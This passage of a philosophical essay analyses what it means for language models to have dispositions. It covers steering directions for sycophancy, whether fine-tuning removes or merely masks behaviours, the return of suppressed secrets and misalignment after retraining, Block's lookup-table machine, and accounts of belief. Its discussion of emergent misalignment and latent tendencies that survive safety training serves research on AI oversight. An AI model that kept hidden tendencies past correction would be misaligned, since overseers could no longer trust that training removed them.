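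One trait name can also cover several mechanisms. When we say that a person checks her work, we usually mean both that she looks for mistakes and that she corrects the ones she finds. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to teach this and similar dispositions to small language models by training them on answers from larger ones. One model with 600 million parameters learned phrases such as "let me reconsider" but did not get better at correcting itself. When a user told it that its first answer was wrong, it recovered 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

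When Sadasivan allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens on a set of programming problems, the untrained model scored 36% and the trained one 28%. In an earlier test, which cut off answers after 512 tokens, the training had appeared to double the model's score, from 14.6% to 29.9%. In another experiment, a larger model learned to present cookery advice in the desired style but included fewer of the correct facts, even though the training answers had contained them. Sadasivan suggests that the model learned the style because all the examples shared it, whereas the facts differed from one example to the next.

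Sadasivan also experimented with *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. He looked for heads he could weaken to change one disposition without harming the content of the answers. None of five attempts clearly worked, and the only promising result disappeared when he repeated the experiment with a different random seed. This is some evidence against the idea that a few heads control each disposition. But the experiments covered only two dispositions in two small models, and a mechanism could be spread over many heads or lie in other parts of the network.

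### What steering shows

When steering along a direction makes a model more sycophantic, it is natural to think that the direction is where the model keeps its sycophancy. A simple example illustrates why this does not follow. Suppose a layer has three activations, x, y and z. Later layers add x and y to get a score for sycophancy, and add y and z to get a score for hallucination. The higher a score, the more often the model shows that trait. Here are three ways to steer it:

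| Added to x, y and z | Sycophancy score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | +1 | −1 |

All three directions increase sycophancy by the same amount. The first also increases hallucination, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third reduces it. Infinitely many other directions would also increase sycophancy, because any addition that raises x + y does so.

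Even in the same model, the direction a researcher finds depends on her examples. If her sycophantic answers differ from the others mainly in y, she will get the first direction and may conclude that sycophancy and hallucination have a common cause. If they differ mainly in x, she will get the second and may conclude that the traits are independent. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable. A quantity is not identifiable if more than one value of it fits the available observations.

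The example also has no discrete mechanism for sycophancy. The activation y helps produce both traits, and x affects sycophancy only through the later weights that add x to y. An engineer can still use the second direction to change sycophancy alone, so the two traits can be separated even though they don't have separate mechanisms.

Steering may also create an influence that the model would not normally have, like the catch on the thermostat. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Anthropic greatly strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, the model named the bridge. The experiment confirmed that the feature could affect the model's answers, but it did not show that the feature normally helps the model answer questions about food.

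If a model already shows a trait, removing or subtracting a direction is better evidence of what the model normally uses than adding a direction to a well-behaved model. Wang and colleagues subtracted the toxic persona feature from misaligned models, and Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from one misaligned model. Both interventions reduced the misalignment, but neither result implies that the direction affects only one trait or that the trait depends only on that direction.

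A direction that controls a trait while a model runs may have a very different effect during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, and on average about 24% of its answers were misaligned. When they repeated the training while steering the model away from the persona direction, the average rose to about 50%, whereas steering along random directions left it at or below its original level. They think training strengthened the persona further to compensate for the steering. An engineer who assumed the direction was the mechanism of misalignment, and suppressed it throughout training to prevent misalignment, would have roughly doubled it.

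## A model trained out of a behaviour: whether the tendency remains

Steering a model away from a habit during training can backfire, but ordinary fine-tuning often stops an unwanted habit. Sometimes a little further training brings it back. This does not show that the fine-tuning only hid the tendency, because the further training also changed the weights and may have recreated a tendency the model had lost.

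### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They trained one network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, nearly always using the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

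This fine-tuning quickly made the network bad at counting *a*'s. But if each change to the weights had been small, Jain and colleagues could restore the old ability by removing 5 to 15 neurons, which made the network worse at counting *b*'s. They could also use a simple formula to work out the number of *a*'s from the network's intermediate activations. They concluded that fine-tuning had added a *wrapper*, a small transformation of the output of an ability the network still had.

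The old counting mechanism must have survived, because the network used it to answer the new question. However, the task made this outcome likely. In a related network, fine-tuning altered the original computation when the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s were unrelated and the weight changes were larger.

Jain and colleagues also trained language models to write short stories with features such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Finally, they trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they taught twists to a model that had never seen any. Another model judged what percentage of the stories contained a twist:

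| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained out of twists, larger weight changes | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained out of twists, smaller weight changes | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four other fine-tuned versions still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining, so they had not stopped. The comparison in the table is also less secure than it looks, because every percentage is a rounded number of sixteenths, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five. The models' prediction errors are better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models predicted stories with twists better than the comparison models ever did.

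*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applied a stricter test to models that had been trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions and then lost much of their reasoning in later training. The researchers decided in advance to count the reasoning as suppressed rather than lost if five updates closed three-quarters of the gap. They report that a few updates restored it. A model without the repeated training barely changed when given the same updates, so the updates probably did not just teach the other models mathematics.

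Nudging the models to reason was not enough to restore their reasoning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* acknowledges that the reasoning is therefore gone in practice for anyone who uses such a model without training it again.

### Two speeds of forgetting

How much survives also depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on passages in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but for a while it could still use a French passage to predict the English text that followed. During that period, putting French back into the training data restored the language immediately. After about a hundred steps, the model's grasp of French began to fade and relearning became much harder.

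The model was briefly like someone who understands French but never speaks it. It still had, and was manifesting, a disposition to interpret French text, and its representations of French were the basis of that disposition. Those representations had probably also been part of the basis for writing French, but it does not follow that the model still had a latent tendency to write it. Fine-tuning had separated two dispositions that partly shared a basis, much as the catch did in the thermostat.

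Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on an artificial grammar. In one experiment, each symbol could be written in six ways, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The networks soon stopped producing the other three, but continued to process them correctly as input for orders of magnitude more training steps.

The researchers explain the difference in speed by distinguishing a steady push from random drift. Each training step uses a random sample of text, so part of every weight change is random. Over 10,000 steps, a steady push moves a weight 10,000 step lengths, while random drift typically moves it only about 100. For t steps of size η, the distances are about ηt and η√t. Tripling the step size should therefore make the effects of a steady push appear three times sooner and those of drift nine times sooner.

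The measurements fitted this account. The time for the behaviour to stop varied with 1/η, while the time for the representations to fade varied with 1/η². Fine-tuning apparently pushed the networks to stop using the deleted forms and eroded their representations of those forms only as a side effect. Adding a strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved these representations.

Soon after one of these networks stops producing the deleted forms, it still represents them as before. Much later, it still doesn't produce them, but it no longer represents them in the same way. If the tendency lasts as long as its old basis does, it can therefore disappear long after the last time anyone could have observed it.

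Relearning speed is an imperfect guide to whether the basis survives, because relearning can be slow even when the old basis is intact. Between the two kinds of forgetting, the networks relearned the more abstract rules of the grammar much faster than a new network learned them. But they relearned the simplest rules more slowly than a new network did, even while the old representations were intact, because the retraining first had to undo the suppression. This comparison used a single network.

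### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin's *electro-fink* is a device that senses when something is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is not live now. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is as fragile as the others from the same production line.

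The sorcerer is a fink because he would remove the disposition, whereas a mask, such as packing or an antidote to a poison, would only block its manifestation. A *mimic* produces the manifestation without the disposition. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* describes an iron pot attached to a grenade with a sensitive detonator. The pot would break if someone struck it, but it is not fragile.

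A model that has stopped writing twists could be like the packed glass or like the dead wire. If it is like the glass, retraining takes away the packing. If it is like the wire, retraining supplies a disposition that the model lacked. Either way, we would see no twists before the retraining and many afterwards. (Strictly, retraining is not a fink, because it is not the stimulus for the behaviour. A request for a story is.)

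Something can lack a disposition but acquire it easily. Water just above freezing needs very little cooling to become hard enough to skate on, but it cannot support a skater yet. Similarly, a model that regains a behaviour after five updates is disposed to *acquire* the tendency under training. It might also have the tendency already, but the five updates alone do not show that.

Whether a suppressed tendency returns also depends on the content of later training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers suppressed a secret that a model had memorised. The suppression survived training on text about the same subject, but the secret returned within three steps of training on the secret itself. Such training can also teach a secret to a model that has never seen it, so the quick return alone is weak evidence that the secret had remained. Better evidence is that the researchers could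 still detect the secret in the model's activations before any retraining.

A behaviour can also return without its old basis. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose behaviour researchers had changed by building a steering direction into their weights. Further fine-tuning sometimes largely reversed the behavioural change, but it reversed only about 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%. The fine-tuning must have compensated for the edit by changing something else.

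Lewis describes a similar glass. It is fragile because of one property, but if someone struck it, it would instantly lose that property and gain another that also makes glass fragile. It would break, but the break would not manifest the fragility the glass has now. A model that regains a behaviour may likewise be manifesting a new tendency, although parts of the old mechanism may still contribute.

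### Lewis's analysis and its limits

The simple conditional analysis goes wrong in all these cases. On Lewis's analysis, whether a thing x has a disposition depends instead on whether x has an intrinsic property B that, together with the stimulus, would cause the manifestation if x kept B for long enough. In its full form, the analysis also requires B and the stimulus to be an *x-complete* cause, which includes all of x's intrinsic properties that help to cause the manifestation but may leave out things outside x. Because of this requirement, a tough glass does not count as fragile just because a sorcerer would make it fragile when someone strikes it. Some property the glass already has might help to cause the breaking, but the property he adds would be needed too. The analysis also correctly counts the glass that he protects as fragile, because that glass would break if it were struck and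 kept its present structure.

Masks and mimics are harder for Lewis's analysis. A fragile glass protected by packing keeps its structure but does not break when struck. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish's structure helps to cause the sound and so the tearing, yet the dish is not fragile. Lewis replies that we should describe dispositions more precisely. The packed glass may be disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and it may be that only breaking by a direct and standard process manifests fragility.

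Sungho Choi uses more precise descriptions of this kind to defend the simple analysis itself. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that nobody can list every possible interference. If we instead exclude whatever would stop a fragile thing from breaking, we are using the idea of fragility to explain fragility.

Lewis's requirement that x keep B makes little difference to a language model, because its weights normally stay the same while it answers. If fine-tuning hides a tendency, it must do so by masking it. We could say that the model is disposed to write twists *when nothing blocks them*, but we would first have to identify what counts as the block. For the counting network, the block is the 5 to 15 neurons that Jain and colleagues removed. For a model whose fine-tuning changed billions of weights slightly, what counts as the block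 is much less clear.

### When the mask is inside

Unlike packing, which is outside the glass, fine-tuning changes the model internally. Handfield and Bird argue that nothing can have a disposition together with an *intrinsic* fink or mask for it. They find it plausible that a glass is not fragile if the sorcerer, instead of standing guard, gives it a lasting enchantment that would change its structure if it were struck.

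Handfield and Bird's example of an intrinsic mask involves two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant but avoids discomfort by adding the enzyme lactase to his milk. Jim's body makes lactase naturally. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim is also intolerant and that his own lactase masks it. Handfield and Bird conclude that an intrinsic mask removes the disposition.

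Choi agrees, and for doubtful cases he has proposed asking whether an exact intrinsic duplicate of the object, under the same laws of nature, could clearly have the disposition. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass clearly would break, but every duplicate of the enchanted glass is enchanted too. The test is easy to apply to a language model, because anyone with the weights can make a perfect copy. Every copy of a model trained out of a behaviour includes the changes that stopped it, so on this test the model does not have the tendency.

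According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of this view include Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and Lauren Ashwell. Kittle (2015) describes Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man may still be strong, because he resembles people who clearly are and because an intrinsic fink plays the same causal role as an extrinsic one. Lewis also leaned towards allowing such cases, but he used the example of the sorcerer's glass so that his argument would not depend on them.

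Everyday psychology seems to support the critics. A man who has given up smoking might still reach for a cigarette whenever someone offers him one, only for his resolve to stop his hand every time. We would normally say that he still has the tendency, even though his resolve is as much a part of him as Jim's lactase is of Jim. Examples like Jim's therefore cannot show that intrinsic masks are always impossible. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* accordingly tries to explain why some dispositions allow intrinsic finks and others do not, whereas Choi rejects them all.

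Handfield and Bird also explain some of these intuitions by asking which object has the disposition. A pile of uranium is disposed to melt down even if a safety mechanism would drop boron rods into it in time to prevent it, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not. *Teleological Dispositions* similarly distinguishes a computer's processor, which is disposed to overheat when it runs many tasks, from the whole computer, which has fans to prevent this.

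This works well for the counting network. The network without the wrapper's neurons is disposed to count *a*'s correctly, although the whole network is not. It also works for low-rank fine-tuning when developers store the changes in a separate file called an adapter. The original weights still have the old tendency, even though the weights and adapter together may not.

But developers can also add the adapter's changes into the original weights. If a weight was 2 and the adapter changes it by −0.5, they store 1.5. The model gives the same answers as before, but no separate part of it now corresponds to the original model, since 1.5 could equally be 1 plus 0.5. If the tendency had survived only as a property of the separate original weights, merging them with the adapter would have destroyed it without changing the model's behaviour.

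One could accept that result, since a change in storage can remove a part. Or one could say that the merged model still has a masked tendency because the old process runs partway before something interrupts it. That claim would need evidence from the model's activations, like the surviving count of *a*'s, rather than from the history of its weights. If the old process no longer runs, the case for saying that the tendency remains is weak.

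Handfield suggests in *Unfinkable dispositions* that a disposition with no localised causal basis may be immune to finks and masks. If so, a tendency that depends on the values of all the weights could be present or absent, but never masked. However, a process involving many weights can happen in stages, and a later stage can interrupt it, so a tendency spread over most of a network could still be masked.

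### Does a model have every tendency?

If a tendency counts as present whenever some prompt would bring it out, a model has almost every tendency. Users can get a model to produce nearly any sentence by asking it to repeat that sentence. Even without such a request, the model could produce the sentence, because it usually gives every possible next token some probability, however small. Saying that a model still has a tendency its developers trained out would then be true but uninteresting.

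When a model produces a behaviour because it was asked to, that is especially poor evidence that the tendency remains. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was worse than the earlier GPT-4.1 at holding back advice that users had not asked for. In tests on 30 scenarios, an instruction to reflect and not to advise unless asked restored its restraint. The paper calls this a latent ability that the model's default behaviour suppresses. That description is reasonable for an ability, but the result doesn't show that GPT-5 had a hidden tendency to hold back, because it may just have been following the instruction.

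David Manley and Ryan Wasserman describe a concrete block that withstands every blow except one of exactly the right force on one tiny spot. The block is not disposed to shatter when struck, but it is disposed to shatter when struck with that force on that spot. On their proportion account, this is because it shatters in very few of the cases in which someone strikes it, but in nearly all of those in which someone hits that spot with that force.

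Suppose that, after fine-tuning, a model shows an unwanted behaviour on 3 of 1,000 ordinary prompts and on 900 of 1,000 prompts of one rare kind. These invented figures support different attributions:

| Stimulus condition | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 0.3% |
| A prompt of the rare kind | 90% |
| Any prompt, if 1 in 10,000 is of the rare kind | 0.31% |
| Any prompt, if half are of the rare kind | 45% |

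If 90% is a suitable proportion and 0.3% is not, the model is disposed to show the behaviour when given a prompt of the rare kind but not an ordinary one. These two claims are compatible, like those about the block. The sentence "The model still has the tendency" omits the stimulus condition, so people who agree on every figure in the table could disagree about whether the sentence is true.

The weights we give to the cases can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model shows the behaviour on 6 of 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 of 1,000 rare ones. It is twice as disposed to the behaviour on ordinary prompts, but only a ninth as disposed on rare ones. If a fraction p of all prompts are rare, the two models have the same overall rate when

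> 0.003(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.006(1 − p) + 0.1p

which gives p ≈ 0.0037, or about 1 prompt in 270. If rare prompts are more common than that, the first model has the stronger tendency overall. If they are less common, the second does.

Barbara Vetter's account of dispositions has no stimulus condition. On her view, a disposition is a kind of possibility, closer to "can break" than to "would break if struck". Something is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, and context may determine what proportion is enough. This avoids the conclusion that the model has every tendency, because a behaviour it *can* show may still be far too rare to count as a tendency.

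Without a stimulus condition, though, whether the attribution is true depends more on which cases are relevant. The model in the table shows the behaviour in about 0.31% of all conversations, but in 90% of the rare kind. Context also has to set the threshold. A rate of 0.3% may be negligible for bad poetry, but an aircraft that crashed on 0.3% of its flights would certainly count as disposed to crash.

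The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for both accounts. There may be infinitely many cases in which a glass breaks and infinitely many in which it does not, and the two sets often have the same cardinality, so counting alone cannot give a proportion. A language model avoids this problem because it accepts prompts only up to a certain length, which makes the number of possible prompts finite. But nearly all of them are random strings of tokens that nobody would type, so counting them equally would mostly measure how the model responds to gibberish.

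We therefore have to give more weight to some prompts than to others. *Teleological Dispositions* cites the objection that a proportion account with such weights is no better than one that appeals to "normal conditions" without explaining what they are. For a model in use, we could at least weight prompts by how often people send them. That would measure the behaviour users are likely to see, but it might badly underestimate what someone could find by looking for the rare prompts.

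The computer processor is a different kind of counterexample. Anyone able to build such a processor would also know that it needed cooling, so in nearly all cases where it runs many tasks, a fan keeps it from overheating. It is still disposed to overheat, which is why it has a fan. Similarly, a model could show a behaviour rarely because a filter blocks its bad answers before users see them. We could check this by counting only the cases without the filter. We cannot do the same for a mask in the weights unless we can say which changes to the weights would remove it.

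Weighting by use also conflicts with Lewis's assumption that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. Suppose a hospital and a games company run identical copies of a model, and the otherwise rare prompts that elicit the behaviour are common at the hospital. The hospital's copy would show the behaviour often and the other hardly ever. A defender of the proportion account can reply that both copies have the same two dispositions, one for ordinary prompts and one for rare prompts. Hospital staff who say "it tends to do this" and games company staff who say "it doesn't" can both be right, because they are talking about different proportions.

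## A lookup table and a language model: what attributing beliefs requires

Measuring how often a model shows a behaviour does not reveal how the model produces it. Two machines could give the same reply to every prompt and work in different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that would reply as sensibly as a person by looking up every reply in a stored table.

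### A machine that looks up its replies

Block wanted a counterexample to a view he drew from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. On this view, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block writes of a capacity rather than a disposition because an intelligent person who is paralysed, or who prefers to seem stupid, may have the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to do so.

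To build the machine, a large team of programmers lists everything the judge could type first and writes one sensible reply to each remark. For each reply, they list everything the judge could type next and write one reply to each of those remarks. They continue until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The remarks and replies form a branching tree. During a conversation, the machine follows the branch that matches the judge's remarks and prints the reply stored there.

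The tree would be too large to build. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 remarks to choose from each time and makes 30 remarks in an hour. That allows 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ different series of remarks, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block is testing a definition, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

Ned Block thinks the lookup-table machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

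Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. The doctrine rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but allows intelligent beings to work in many different ways. Martians might behave just like us but reason differently, for instance by translating every sentence into a logical language while we reason directly in English. Block would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

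*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the relevant fact about the machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its processes. The machine cannot discuss this morning's news or carry on after the hour is up. But Block points out that the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, and could prepare a tree for a test of any fixed length. A larger tree can fix each particular fault, so the objection needs a fault that no tree could fix. No tree covers a conversation of unlimited length, but no person could finish one either.

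### Separate entries and shared knowledge

Block's machine almost has a separate mechanism for each disposition. Each reply it is disposed to give after a particular series of remarks has its own entry in the tree, and a programmer could change that entry without affecting the other replies. The replies share only the procedure that searches the tree.

Yet the machine has no separate mechanism for anything we would ordinarily call a belief. Suppose the programmers write Aunt Bertha's replies on the assumption that she knows Paris is the capital of France. Even if only one in a million of the 10⁹⁰ final replies depends on that assumption, that is 10⁸⁴ entries. Changing one of them would make the machine name Lyon after one exact series of remarks, but it would still name Paris after all the others. To make it consistently treat Lyon as the capital, a programmer would have to find and rewrite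 every relevant entry.

The machine is like Evans's speaker who has a separate state for each of a hundred sentences and therefore no state for the name *a*. Its replies about Paris have a common cause, the programmers' knowledge, but that knowledge had its effect before the conversation began. Nothing in the machine is both specifically about Paris and part of the explanation for all these replies.

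If the machine has no beliefs, a shortage of discrete mechanisms is unlikely to be the reason. A better explanation is that it lacks the right kind of *shared* structure. Block commits to less. He says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and he regrets that he cannot say more. But a general principle is a kind of shared structure, because a system can use it many times, as someone who adds by columns uses the same 200 cases for all her sums.

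Sharing between entries is not sufficient by itself. The programmers could save space by storing each common phrase once and letting many entries refer to it. Replies about France, Peru and Japan would then all use the same stored phrase, "the capital is". The entries would no longer be discrete, but the machine would be no more intelligent than before, because the sharing would depend on the wording of the replies and not their subject matter. Davies's grid of memory cells has the same defect, since the nutrients that a whole row shares are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

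A language model has far too few weights to be a table of every conversation, but it could still store a great many answers and fill the gaps with shallow rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this possibility and cite experiments on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When the training games included only three of these openings, the model was equally successful at games with the fourth, for which a table of the training games would have had no entries. Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge evidence that some of Othello-GPT's success comes from a patchwork of rules of thumb working alongside a more general representation of the board.

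### Believing that Paris is the capital of France

Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Block's lookup-table machine could give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model *believes* that Paris is the capital. The main theories of belief differ over what else to look for.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two versions. *Narrow dispositionalism* counts only behavioural and cognitive dispositions, while *wide dispositionalism* also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences.

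Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a broad dispositional account of belief. On his view, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted when she sees them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. It does not matter what sort of brain supports these dispositions, or whether she has a brain at all. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them extraverted, but being an extravert consists in having a pattern of dispositions, and anyone with exactly the same pattern is equally extraverted. If he is right about traits, a model could be sycophantic whatever mechanism produced its flattery.

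Because it is unclear whether any AI system is conscious, Schwitzgebel also defines a substitute for belief that leaves consciousness out. A model has this substitute with respect to Paris if it does the following:

- It consistently gives Paris as the capital when someone asks.
- It frequently relies on this when it is relevant to another question.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it.
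- It keeps doing all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thinks the models of early 2025 came close enough for facts as familiar as this one, but not in general. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, said that manganese is number 25 and iron is number 27, then listed iron as number 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well get this right, but the example still illustrates why one correct answer is not enough to attribute a belief, since this reply also contained the correct answer.

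Dispositionalism requires that something support a belief's pattern of dispositions, but the same basis can support other beliefs too. It also doesn't require that each belief be separable from the others. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France presumably also believes that France has a capital, and it is hard to see how she could lose only the second belief.

This tolerance makes Block's machine awkward for dispositionalists. The machine gives the right answers about Paris and draws the right conclusions, and if the judge tells it something new, it moves to a branch where the replies take that into account. A narrow dispositionalist therefore seems to have no reason to deny that it has beliefs, at least for an hour. A wide dispositionalist could deny this because the machine has no conscious experiences, but then the lookup table would be irrelevant unless it was the reason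 the machine had none.

### Representations and rational agents

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum criticised dispositionalism in a 2018 paper on belief in cognitive science. According to Schwitzgebel, they object that describing belief only at the surface is unscientific, and that a proper theory would characterise it by the underlying cognitive architecture. Quine's comparison with diseases helps explain the objection's appeal, since doctors who have found the germ that causes an illness no longer define it by its symptoms.

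Schwitzgebel replies that studying the architecture gives us a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, and that a general account should also cover aliens and machines. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different architecture. If we said that Jordan only "schmelieved" it, we would soon want a word for what the two share, and that word would be more useful than "believe" or "schmelieve." Schwitzgebel also thinks the search for stored beliefs creates pseudo-puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has stored.

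His reply is persuasive against anyone who reserves belief for systems built like us. But the rival view, *representationalism*, need not be so restrictive. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Jordan could have such a state despite his unusual architecture. Block's machine has many entries that contain the word "Paris", but no single state that plays the role of a belief about Paris across different conversations. Representationalists can therefore deny that the machine has the belief without denying that Jordan does.

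Representationalism requires a basis, and to some extent it requires that each belief have its own. If believing that Paris is the capital and believing that Paris lies on the Seine have different contents, they must be different states. But different states can share parts, just as two sentences can share a word. They could even be different patterns of activation in the same neurons. The representations must be separable in the sense that each can play a causal role the others do not, which is one of the conditions of propositional modularity, but an engineer need not be able to delete one without changing anything else.

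*Interpretationism*, associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, is closer to dispositionalism. Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them together best explains its behaviour. Robert Stalnaker writes that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it may believe that answer and want to inform us, or it may believe the capital is Lyon and want to mislead us. Only its other behaviour can help us choose between these explanations.

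Interpretationists require no particular inner state, so like narrow dispositionalists they have trouble excluding Block's machine. They also have a reason to expect that beliefs will often not be separable. Suppose someone edits a model so that it gives Lyon as the capital of France, but its other answers still place the French government in the capital and in Paris. These answers are inconsistent, so an interpretationist may be unsure which belief the edit changed, or whether the model now has a definite belief about the capital.

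| | Does a belief need a causal basis? | Must the basis be its own? | Must the belief be separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | Something must support the dispositions | No | No |
| Representationalism | Yes, a state that represents what the system believes | Yes, but it can share parts with others | It must be able to play its own causal role |
| Interpretationism | No particular inner state | No | No, since beliefs come as a package |

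### Looking inside for beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations. Much of their evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers trained to read some property off a model's activations. In Othello-GPT, probes classified each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, although the model's training data contained only lists of moves.

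A probe might find information that the model never uses, because a sufficiently powerful probe could read the past moves from the activations and compute the position from them. To test whether the model uses the position, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, and the model began to predict moves that suited the altered board. In Block's terms, this is a promising kind of shared structure, because one representation of a square can influence every prediction to which that square is relevant, and the same activations represent all 64 squares at once.

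A system that represents a board does not necessarily have beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises them. *Accuracy* requires the system's beliefs to be true where we would expect it to get things right. *Coherence* requires them to fit together logically. *Uniformity* requires the system to represent truth in the same way across different subjects, and *use* requires the representations to guide what the system does.

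None of these conditions requires a part of the network that serves only one belief. Uniformity instead requires a common way of representing truth that all the beliefs share. A network that marked each statement as true in a different way would fail this condition, even if it separated the statements cleanly.

Researchers disagree about whether models have one. As Friedman and Duede recount, one early probe seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, but it failed when other researchers tested it on statements containing "not". Later work suggested that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses its meaning when a statement is negative. In simplified form, the directions work like this:

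| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | + | + |
| Lyon is the capital of France | − | − |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | + | − |
| Paris is not the capital of France | − | + |

The directions agree on the first two statements, so a probe trained only on such statements could use either. If it used the direction that depends on negation, it would misclassify both negative statements. A researcher who never tested negative statements would think she had found a general representation of truth.

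Friedman and Duede also doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from *acceptance*. A person accepts a claim when she treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance also varies with what is at stake. A model that endorses a user's politics might believe what it says, or might only accept it for that conversation. To find out, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model's answers change.

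### Weights, activations and memories

Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* beliefs, which are active in a person's mind, from *dispositional* beliefs, which a person has even while asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would store its dispositional representations and its activations would contain its occurrent ones. This fits the model that knows the capital of France, since it can answer correctly tomorrow even if nobody mentions France today. But if the weights store many facts in superposition, there may be no separate part of them that corresponds to the fact about Paris. A representationalist could then follow Block and Jackson and identify the stored belief with the model's disposition to produce the right pattern of activation.

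Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a reason to doubt that a model's weights store beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence. Evidence from a user changes a model's activations but not its weights, so the model could have occurrent beliefs even if Helton is right. Its weights would then store something that guides its answers as a belief would, but that evidence from a user can't change.

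Some systems also keep information outside the network. The *language agents* described in *AI Wellbeing* keep a record of important memories and feed them into a language model each day to plan the next. Suppose one memory reads "the meeting has moved to Friday". An engineer could delete that sentence and leave the others, so the agent's information about the meeting is discrete, like an entry in Block's table. Unlike a table entry, the sentence can influence every plan and answer to which the date is relevant. It does so only through the model's weights, which also process all the other memories.

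### Starting from behaviour

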